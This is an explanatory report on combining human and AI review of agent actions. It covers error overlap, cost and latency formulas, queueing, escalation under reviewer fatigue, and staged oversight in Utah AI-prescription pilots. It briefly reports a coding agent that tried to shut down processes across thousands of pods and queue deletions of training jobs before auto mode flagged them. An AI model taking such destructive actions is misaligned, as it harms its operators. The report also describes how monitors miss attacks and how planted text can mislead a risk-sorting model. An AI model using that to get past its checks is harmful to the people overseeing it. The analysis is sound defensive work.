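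Part of the models' advantage came from general caution. They endorsed legitimate low-risk investments 44.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for people. Some of the frauds were also easy to recognize because they promised mathematically impossible returns. The human participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence of how professional fraud investigators would perform.

Faked photographs were much harder for both people and models. This matters to the refund shop because online customers have reportedly used AI-altered pictures of damaged goods to get refunds. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) took 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes and used six image generators to make 1,200 fake versions. They showed images from this collection to 136 members of the public and four models.

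The four models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. People judged that generator's pictures correctly 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The models tended to fail on the same images, but people's errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors.

A second reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the model's isn't necessarily useful. An employee who tossed a coin for each photograph would catch half of the fakes the model missed, but would also reject half of the genuine photographs. A human reviewer has to do better than chance on the cases the model misses, and the people in this test did not on the hardest fakes. The shop should therefore treat a customer's photograph of a cracked kettle as weak evidence, even if both an employee and a model have accepted it.

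### Breast screening

Medical researchers have published the same kind of two-by-two count as Anthropic's, but with specialists as the human reviewers. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 women who had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. They ran commercial AI software on the women's X-rays and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports.

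| | Dangerous commands | Breast cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both caught | 137 (13.0%) | 205 (45.2%) |
| Only the machine caught | 800 (76.0%) | 66 (14.5%) |
| Only the person caught | 6 (0.6%) | 38 (8.4%) |
| Neither caught | 110 (10.4%) | 145 (31.9%) |

The software alone found 59.7% of the cancers, and the radiologists alone found 53.5%. Together they found 68.1%, so the radiologists added more than eight percentage points to the software's result. The testers in Anthropic's experiment added about half a point.

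The radiologists' errors were about as independent of the software's errors as the testers' were of auto mode's. The radiologists found 20.8% of the cancers that the software missed, which is about 39% of their overall detection rate of 53.5%. The testers blocked 5.2% of the commands that auto mode missed, which is about 38% of their overall blocking rate of 13.6%. The radiologists helped more because their overall rate was about four times as high and because the software left more for them to find.

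Human and automated reviewers are likely to make some of the same mistakes when certain cases are difficult for everyone. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI failed to locate 13 cancers, and human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on the same cancers. In Jung and colleagues' study, doctors used other means, such as ultrasound, to find the 145 cancers that both reviewers missed. If neither an employee nor an AI reviewer can detect a false claim from the customer's email, the shop may gain more from checking the courier's records than from asking a third reviewer to read the email.

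People and AI can also miss different kinds of cases. According to *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, when the two disagreed, the cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the cancers that people missed.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested a combined review by radiologists and AI. Two radiologists read the X-rays of each of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's result, and a panel then discussed every case that either radiologist or the AI had flagged. The radiologists found 105 of the 115 known cancers, including 13 that the AI missed, and the AI found 102, including 10 that the radiologists missed. The study could not count cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed.

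Adding the AI raised the number of cases for the panel from 1,403 to 2,264. It also led to 149 more women being called back for further tests, ten of whom had cancer. The additional cancers were mostly of a less aggressive type, while four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

### Turning different errors into better decisions

Shi and colleagues looked for ways to combine human and machine judgments on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of them, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the groups were right on 12.7%, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

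No practical method came close to that figure on average. The researchers tested many rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident the person and the model were, across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. To use the difference in errors, a system has to recognize when the model is wrong, and the confidence measures were not reliable enough for this.

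AI help made people's errors more like the model's. In one method, people saw up to three possible answers from the model, each with a short explanation. They were right on 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. In another method, the model divided the task into parts and was meant to leave the uncertain ones to the person, and the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed by only about one to two points, so measuring it alone would have missed the loss. On the detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second.

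Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the change. They also chose tasks that are difficult for models, which left more room for people to contribute than in a job where the model is usually right. Forecasting offers less room. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and models tended to err in the same direction, and that changing the model's instructions rarely made the combined forecasts better than the human forecasts alone.

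Because the overlap varies so much between tasks, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that each hospital measure it on its own cases before adopting a language model. The refund shop could do the same with past refunds whose correct outcomes it knows. An employee and the AI reviewer would judge each one without seeing the other's answer. The shop would then count the bad refunds that only the employee caught and the valid ones that only the employee refused.

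## Calculating delay, cost and remaining risk

Once the shop has counted the bad refunds each reviewer catches and the valid ones each refuses, it can work out whether a check is worth the cost. To do so, it has to express errors, labor and losses in one unit, such as dollars per action.

### Expected cost per action

The expected cost of one action under a check is:

C = k + (1 − p) × f × B + p × m × H

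- C is the expected cost per action, in dollars.
- k is the price of running the check once, including the value of any delay.
- p is the prevalence.
- f is the false-block rate.
- B is the average cost of a needless block, such as an employee's time or a lost customer.
- m is the miss rate.
- H is the average harm from a dangerous action that takes effect.

With no check, the expected cost is p × H, so a check pays for itself when C is lower than that.

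In the earlier refund example, 0.1% of actions were dangerous, and the check missed 10% of those and blocked 1% of harmless ones. Suppose each run of the check costs a tenth of a cent, a needless block costs 50 cents of an employee's time, and a dangerous refund loses $200 on average. The shop's expected cost per action is then 0.1 cents for the check, about 0.5 cents for needless blocks and 2 cents for missed dangerous refunds, or about 2.6 cents in total. Without the check, it would be 20 cents, so over 10,000 actions the check reduces the expected cost from $2,000 to about $260. Misses make up more than three quarters of the remaining cost, so a lower miss rate could save the shop much more than a cheaper check.

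The formula can also compare two settings of the same check. In Anthropic's March figures for auto mode, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% but cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, and ignoring the price of the second stage, the first stage alone is better only if a missed danger costs more than about 780 times as much as a needless block. That threshold is about $16 if a needless block costs two cents for a retry, and about $390 if it costs 50 cents of somebody's time.

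The last term, p × m × H, is the remaining risk. The refund check lets through an average of one dangerous action per 10,000 actions. In any 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one miss is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

H is usually the hardest value to estimate, because rare large losses can dominate it. If 99 in 100 dangerous refunds lose $60 each and the other leads to a $100,000 theft, the average harm is about $1,060, almost 18 times what a shop would estimate if it had seen only the smaller losses. Coding agents can also cause very large losses. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

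### How long each check takes

Delay is part of k because harmless actions also have to wait for the check. Published response times may be means, medians or 99th percentiles (P99). Half of requests finish within the median time, and 99% finish within the P99. A few very slow requests can raise the mean and the P99 while leaving the median almost unchanged.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) timed a small local classifier and the pattern-matching code that runs before it. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models that answer directly with reasoning guards, which write out an argument before they answer. Llorente-Saguer timed a probe on small language models, and *Persona Guardrail* gives times for a guard model that Uber runs in production.

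| Check | Typical time | Slowest cases (P99) | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern-matching rules (Ahmed and colleagues) | Under 0.1 ms | Not given | Google Colab machine with a Tesla T4 GPU |
| Probe sharing the model's own pass (Llorente-Saguer) | About 4 ms | Not given | RTX 3070 laptop GPU |
| Probe running separately (Llorente-Saguer) | 26 ms | Not given | RTX 3070 laptop GPU |
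| Small local classifier (Ahmed and colleagues) | Median 41 ms, mean 53 ms | 326 ms | Tesla T4 GPU |
| Uber's guard model (*Persona Guardrail*) | Median 19–25 ms | 77–104 ms | One accelerator, network time excluded |
| Guard models with 7–9 billion parameters (Llorente-Saguer) | 50–90 ms | Not given | RTX 3090 GPU |
| Reasoning guards with 1–8 billion parameters (Liu and colleagues) | 425–792 ms | Not given | Batches of eight, hardware not stated |
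| Person | 30 seconds (assumed) | Depends on the queue | |

The differences between rows are only a rough guide, because the tests used different machines and inputs. Llorente-Saguer measured 50 ms for WildGuard and 74 ms for Llama Guard 3, while Liu and colleagues measured 74 ms for WildGuard and 29 ms for Llama Guard 3. In the second test, WildGuard wrote about 21 tokens per answer and Llama Guard 3 about three, which may explain part of the reversal. A company should time a check on its own hardware with its own messages.

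A fixed rule can take much longer if it has to search records, as Jing's gate did with its long log.

Reasoning guards are slow because they write roughly 270 tokens before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues trained a guard to do this reasoning in its internal states instead of in words. It took 27 to 57 ms and was slightly more accurate than the guard it was based on. If an auditor wants an explanation, a separate model can write one in another 218 to 245 ms.

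Uber's times are short partly because the model answers with a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of each input is also the same from one request to the next, so the system can reuse earlier computation. Commercial models accessed over the internet couldn't consistently meet the company's target of answering 90% of calls within 100 ms. The P99 also rose with load, from 77 ms at five requests per second to 104 ms at fifty.

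The system is fast partly because it rejects prompts over a length limit, which make up 2.1% of the total, without examining them. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1%, which can't include these rejections if most of the long prompts are harmless.

Vendors of AI reviewers give no comparable measurements. Anthropic says only that auto mode may slightly increase the latency of tool calls, and OpenAI monitors the delay that Auto-review adds but has not published it. Auto mode's delay is uneven because only flagged calls go through its second stage. Suppose the first stage takes half a second and the second takes four seconds. With 8.5% of harmless actions reaching the second stage, the average wait for a harmless action would be about 0.8 seconds, but those 8.5% would wait 4.5 seconds.

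A task with more checks is more likely to include a slow one. If each check has an independent 1% chance of being unusually slow, about 18% of tasks with 20 checks will include at least one slow check. A time limit can prevent long waits, but some checks will then fail to finish. If the shop gave Ahmed and colleagues' classifier 326 ms to answer, about 1% of requests would time out, and the shop would have to block them or let them through unchecked. Ahmed and colleagues timed only 100 prompts, so their P99 depends on one or two slow requests and could be quite different in practice.

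### Checks that run before or alongside the model

OpenAI recommends a blocking check, which has to finish before the agent starts, when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. It recommends a parallel check, which runs alongside the agent, when a shorter wait matters more than avoiding wasted work.

If a check takes 0.8 seconds and the agent takes four, a customer waits 4.8 seconds with a blocking check and four with a parallel one. The parallel check wastes the agent's work on rejected requests, but this usually costs little. If the check rejects 1% of requests and each run of the agent costs five cents, the waste averages 0.05 cents per request.

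Parallel checks are unsafe when the agent can do something irreversible before the check finishes. If the refund agent calls the payment tool after 0.5 seconds and the check reports an attack at 0.8 seconds, the report comes 0.3 seconds after the money was sent. A faster check reduces this risk. Ahmed and colleagues' classifier usually answers within 41 ms, so it would nearly always finish before an agent that makes its first payment after 200 ms, but an occasional slow answer would still come too late.

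The shop can keep most of the time saving if the agent reads the email and drafts a reply while the check runs, and the refund service holds payment until the result arrives. The same hold should apply to anything that sends information out, even fetching a web page, because the page's address can carry a customer's details to whoever runs the site.

An output check that needs the complete reply can't overlap with the agent in this way. Uber makes both its input and output checks blocking, so both add delay to every exchange.

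### From 10,000 actions to three interruptions

Trębacz and colleagues show how a sandbox and an AI reviewer reduce the work left for people. In their snapshot of coding agents inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The AI reviewer, Auto-review, examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

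The table assumes that a person takes 30 seconds per action and costs $60 an hour, or 50 cents per review. This is close to the cost of human content moderation in Levi and colleagues' test, about 65 cents per video.

| What a person reviews | Actions | Time | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 83 hours | $5,000 |
| Actions that leave the sandbox | 720 | 6 hours | $360 |
| Cases where the agent stops and asks | 3 | 90 seconds | $1.50 |

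The sandbox removes far more review work than Auto-review does, without evaluating any action. The snapshot doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were correct, so it measures interruptions rather than safety. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the work and how the operator sets up the sandbox.

The agent's waiting time can cost more than the reviewer's labor. If a user takes five minutes to notice each prompt, 720 prompts leave the agent idle for 60 hours. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted auto mode, developers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. Fewer interruptions may partly explain this, but productive developers may also have been more likely to turn it on.

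An AI reviewer's running cost seems modest. Anthropic says auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and in August 2026 it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on most plans for those tokens. A company that builds its own reviewer still pays for every call.

### What happens when cases queue

A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per case can handle 120 cases an hour. Delays can occur even when fewer than 120 arrive, because cases arrive unevenly. Several may come at once, and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to clear them.

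The simplest queueing model assumes one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary around an average. If the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive, the average time per case, including the wait, is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case | 99% of cases finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
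| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 30 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |

At 120 cases an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. The calculation is for a steady flow of work, so a burst of cases after a bad batch of kettles would cause longer waits than those calculated.

Because waits rise steeply, a slightly less accurate check can overwhelm the reviewer. Suppose the refund agent takes 9,000 actions an hour and sends every blocked one to an employee. At a false-block rate of 1%, about 90 cases arrive each hour, and each takes two minutes on average, including the wait. If the false-block rate rises to 1.27%, about 114 cases arrive each hour, and the average time rises to ten minutes. An employee who sees 19 cases waiting may also start to hurry, which would raise the miss rate.

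At 114 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would reduce the average time from ten minutes to about 39 seconds. However, each reviewer would be busy less than half the time, and the labor cost per case would rise from about 53 cents to $1.05. The earlier 50-cent figure assumes a reviewer who is never idle, which in practice means very long waits, so a shop that wants quick answers should budget for some idle time.

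### The value of a second check

A company that already uses an automated check may want a person to review every action the machine allows. The expected saving per action is:

V = p × m × c × H

Here c is the share of the machine's misses that the person catches. With the rates from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers (m = 11% and c = 5%), a prevalence of 0.1% and $10,000 of harm from each dangerous action that gets through, the person saves:

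0.001 × 0.11 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $0.055

The company spends 50 cents on labor to save 5.5 cents. If the harm is $1 million, the same review saves $5.50 and is worth doing, even though the reviewer misses 95% of what the machine missed.

A more attentive reviewer changes the result. The table compares the testers with a hypothetical reviewer who catches half of the machine's misses, working either at the testers' speed or at two minutes per action.

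| Reviewer | Labor per action | Saving at $10,000 of harm | Saving at $1 million of harm | Harm at which review pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 5% in 30 seconds | $0.50 | $0.055 | $5.50 | $91,000 |
| Catches 50% in 30 seconds | $0.50 | $0.55 | $55 | $9,100 |
| Catches 50% in two minutes | $2.00 | $0.55 | $55 | $36,000 |

At $10,000 of harm, the attentive reviewer's check is barely worth its cost if it takes 30 seconds, and not worth it if it takes two minutes. The testers' 5% is also uncertain. Its confidence interval is roughly 2% to 11%, so the break-even harm could be from about $41,000 to $227,000.

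These figures leave out the harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. If the reviewer blocks 1% of harmless actions and each block costs $5, the company loses another 5 cents per action. That nearly cancels the 5.5 cents saved when the harm is $10,000, even before counting labor.

The company should do the calculation separately for each kind of action, because H varies so much. The refund service caps automatic refunds at $200. With the same prevalence and machine miss rate, even a perfect reviewer would save at most 2.2 cents per refund, so paying someone 50 cents to review each one makes no financial sense. The cap would not limit the harm from an agent that could export the customer database, and human review of that export might easily be worth the money.

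### When harm outruns the reviewer

The calculations so far treat each dangerous action as a separate loss. When a fault repeats, the loss keeps growing until somebody stops the system. This happened to the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, after a faulty software installation. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's order router sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The router was conventional trading software, but an AI agent with a payment tool could also repeat an error faster than anyone could review it.

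Over the 45 minutes, the router sent an average of about 1,500 orders a second, and Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $5 million during a 30-second review and about $100 million during the ten-minute wait in the busy queue described above.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems produced 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, says the firm kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the fault. Knight's risk-monitoring tool couldn't stop orders when the firm exceeded its capital limits. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't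 own in 74 others, according to the SEC order as quoted by Courthouse News.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required automatic limits for brokers and dealers with direct access to the market. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that these firms' controls must address erroneous and duplicate orders, as well as orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls immediately before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

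Such a comparison is an ordinary fixed rule. If Knight had stopped the router after 100 outgoing orders per customer order, the limit would have applied at 21,200 orders. At its average rate, the router would have reached that number in about 14 seconds, less than the 30 seconds assumed for one human review.

A limit must also be low enough to be effective. Lofchie reports in *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* that, in a later case under the same rule, the SEC said a firm had set its controls "so high that it rendered them ineffective". The firm's erroneous orders disrupted markets at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014. If an agent issued a $200 refund every second, the refund shop's daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after ten seconds, while a limit of $200,000 would let it continue for almost 17 minutes.

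## Deciding which cases go to a person

A spending limit can stop a malfunctioning agent, but someone still has to decide what to do with the refunds the limit holds up. If the shop sends all of them to an employee, it pays for many reviews that change nothing, and the employee checks each one less carefully as they pile up. The shop needs a way to pick out the cases that a person is likely to decide better than a machine.

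### Sorting actions into four classes

Official guidance usually starts with the action rather than the model's confidence. Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user (reviewed in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows read-only actions without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

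The shop can build a similar procedure from four properties of an action: whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it could do, how clearly the shop has permitted it, and how long it can wait. It takes the first step below that applies:

1. If a fixed rule forbids the action, refuse it automatically.
2. If the action could cause a large loss that nobody can undo, or the decision depends on facts missing from the records, send it to a person.
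3. If a fixed rule clearly permits the action, approve it automatically.
4. Otherwise, send it to an AI reviewer. These are actions with limited harm whose permission depends on reading ordinary prose.

How long a case can safely wait determines what should happen before a person reviews it. A shop can hold a refund overnight. If someone seems to be emptying a customer's account, waiting is dangerous, so software should freeze the account immediately, which is easy to reverse, and let an employee decide whether to unfreeze it.

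Applied to the refund agent, the procedure gives these results:

| Proposed action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible harm | Is it permitted? | Can it wait? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order named in the ticket | Nothing to undo | Very small | Yes, by a standing rule | No need | Approve automatically |
| Send a fixed sentence confirming a refund | No | Very small | Yes, once the refund has gone through | Yes | Approve automatically |
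| Refund $60 to the original card for a kettle reported as cracked | Sometimes | At most $200 | Depends on what the email says | Yes | AI reviewer |
| Send a reply that the agent wrote itself | No | Usually small | Depends on the wording | Yes | AI reviewer |
| Refund an order that belongs to someone else | Sometimes | At most $200 | No | Yes | Refuse automatically |
| Export the customer database | No | Very large | No | Yes | Refuse automatically |
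| Refund $900 for an oven | Sometimes | $900 | Only with approval | Yes | Person |
| Pay a goodwill refund for a "fair complaint" | Sometimes | At most $200 | The policy requires judgment | Yes | Person |
| Refund a customer whose original card is closed | Rarely | The full payment | The records don't settle it | Yes | Person |
| Issue a refund that takes the day's total above $2,000 | Sometimes | Grows with each refund | Not without approval | Yes | Hold automatically, then person |

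This procedure lets the $60 refund go through without review, whereas AWS would have a person approve even low-risk changes. With automatic refunds capped at $200, even a perfect reviewer would save the shop only about two cents per refund, far less than the review costs.

AWS also warns against letting a language model sort actions by risk if it has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because planted text could cause it to label a dangerous action as low-risk. The shop should therefore sort with ordinary code, using the type of action, the amount and the customer's history. A model can suggest a class, but code should check it.

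Employees will sometimes want to approve a whole group of cases at once. AWS accepts this for routine actions if each approval is narrow, leaves a record and can be withdrawn. "Refund up to $60 for kettles from batch 14 until June 30" would qualify, but "Approve all kettle refunds" would remove human review from those refunds altogether.

The procedure also needs a rule for when nobody responds. The shop could alert a second employee after an hour and refuse the action if that person doesn't respond either. Before using the procedure, the shop should test it on last month's cases and count how many would have gone to a person. If there are more than the staff can read properly, the shop can write clearer rules or assign more people.

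### Systems that decide only when confident

Sorting by type of action treats every $60 refund alike, although some claims are much harder to judge than others. In selective classification, a model decides a case only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes on the rest. Two numbers describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides.
- Selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

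Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims. At a strict threshold, the model might decide 700 and get seven wrong, for a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 1%. At a looser threshold, it might decide 900 and get 36 wrong, for a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 4%. The looser threshold saves the employee 200 reviews, but the model makes 29 more errors. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve, which the shop can use to choose a threshold.

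The method works only if the model's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult. Many were ambiguous, some hid what they did, and others looked alarming but were harmless. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the risk of the others.

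The scores did not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well. To avoid allowing any of the 83 dangerous actions, the system had to escalate nearly all the safe ones. Averaged over the curve, about 37% of the actions it allowed were dangerous, compared with 66% if it had allowed everything. A stronger model lowered the average only from 37.3% to 35.1%. The actions were unusually hard to judge, so a refund desk with mostly routine claims could expect a better curve.

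### Why the model's uncertainty is not enough

Selective classification estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do any better. A case can be hard for both. Learning to defer addresses this by training the system to hand over the cases that a person handles better. For a case x, the rule is to hand it over when:

(machine's chance of error on x − person's chance of error on x) × cost of an error > cost of the review

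If an error costs $60 and a review costs 50 cents, the person's chance of error has to be at least 0.8 percentage points lower than the machine's to justify the review. The table compares this rule with one that sends a case to a person whenever the model's estimate of its own chance of error is above 10%. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of claim | Error the model expects | Model's actual error | Employee's error | Rule based on the model's uncertainty | Better choice of the two |
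|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim that matches the records | 1% | 1% | 2% | Model | Model |
| "Please sort out my kettle" | 30% | 30% | 5% | Employee | Employee |
| Claim that rests on a convincing photograph | 40% | 40% | 50% | Employee | Model |
| Twelve sudden claims from one delivery route | 3% | 60% | 5% | Model | Employee |

The uncertainty rule gets the last two rows wrong. The employee recognizes faked photographs no better than chance, so the review adds cost and errors. In the last row, the model classifies the twelve claims as fraud with high confidence because it has no information about the courier's van crash. The rule therefore never sends these claims to the employee who knows about the crash.

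Empirical results are consistent with this. In Shi and colleagues' study, rules that chose which cases went to a person based mostly on confidence did no better on average than people alone or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

Training a system to defer to a person requires past cases that include the correct answer, the model's answer and the person's answer. The person must have decided without seeing the model's answer, or the data will overstate how often the two agree. Few shops have thousands of such cases, but a shop can apply the same idea by hand. When it compares an employee with the AI reviewer on past refunds, it could include 50 claims of each common kind, then send the employee only the kinds in which the employee made clearly fewer costly errors than the AI. A difference of one or two errors in 50 claims could easily be chance.

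The results also go out of date, because a new employee may be good at different cases and a new model may no longer need help with the old ones. According to Turan, most research on learning to defer assumes that the expert's accuracy stays fixed. One exception is FALCON, a method that includes fatigue curves. Another method, DeCCaF, keeps each expert's accuracy fixed but limits how many cases the expert receives.

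### When more review lets more danger through

A reviewer who tires becomes less accurate as the system sends more cases. Turan simulated this with a formula for the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases the reviewer has already received, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect up to C cases, after which the share of dangerous actions caught falls by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at a load of 35 cases and 20% at a load of 65 or more.

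Turan applied the formula to the 125 actions at different escalation thresholds. A dangerous action got through if the system allowed it without review or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
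| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer and let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending all 125 let through about 47. In an earlier calculation, Turan ignored fatigue, assumed a perfect reviewer, and weighted a missed action 5 or 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, depending on its severity. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

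This is a simulation, and the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue. Turan chose the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor rather than measuring them in people. The formula also doesn't include recovery, so breaks wouldn't help the simulated reviewer.

The result also depends on the order of the cases. In the simulation, harmless cases weaken review when they reach the reviewer before dangerous ones. The shop can avoid this by holding its refunds and putting the riskiest first in the queue, so that an extra low-risk case at the end takes no attention from those ahead of it. Under Turan's formula, adding cases in that order could never let more danger through. A coding agent that waits for each answer before continuing can't reorder its requests this way.

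Turan's labels are uncertain too. They are one person's judgments. Turan checked how contestable they were with three AI personas (a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer) instead of human labelers. The personas' agreement was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did.

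Studies of real people support the direction of the effect but not the numbers. Anthropic's paid testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session, but they approved most of them even early on, whereas Turan's formula assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. The experiment didn't vary how many cases the system sent them, so it can't show which escalation rate is best. Anthropic's data on how people use agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarize, suggest that some users ration their attention themselves. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. The summary doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

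An attacker could also take advantage of a tired reviewer. Turan simulated such attacks against two policies, one that escalated 88% of harmless actions and one that escalated 26%. At one point, 40% of attacks succeeded against the first policy and none succeeded against the second, but persistent attackers eventually reached a success rate of about 80% against both.

The simulation gives the refund shop a reason to test a lower escalation rate, but not to adopt 64%. The shop could vary the number of cases per shift and plant errors to measure how many bad refunds its employees catch at each level.

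### Utah's acne prescriptions

An organization can also start by having a person review every case, then reduce that review as evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues call this graduated autonomy. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot of this kind in Utah, in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne.

The Utah pilot limits possible harm before any physician looks at a case. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves only adults, can't prescribe oral drugs and doesn't cover severe acne. It uses structured clinical data and images of the patient's face to choose from a list of preapproved treatments, so it can't prescribe anything else.

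Review then loosens in three stages, though published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description.

| Stage | ABC News, quoting the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | A physician approves every prescription first |
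| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample each week |

ABC News reports that the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

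These conditions can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If physicians would disagree with 7% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. If none of the 100 has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one, as high as 0.6%. Agreement can also overstate accuracy if the physicians see the system's choice before making their own.

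The last stage depends heavily on side effects being reported. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only after the patient has been harmed and has told someone.

In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah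 Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

That objection is more serious when the possible harm is greater. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's list covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medication. Occasional review is harder to defend for that list than for a short list of skin treatments. But Doctronic only renews drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, while Nolla's system makes the first decision.

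Nolla's review stages are contractually binding. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the oversight methods in its proposal, and all parties must sign any change. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical harm from the system's outputs. But the agreement can relax only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether federal law treats the system as a medical device and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe.

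### Where the law requires a person

A company's sorting procedure must also follow any law that reserves a decision for a person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Bengio and colleagues quote its requirements that a person be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. Reviewers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

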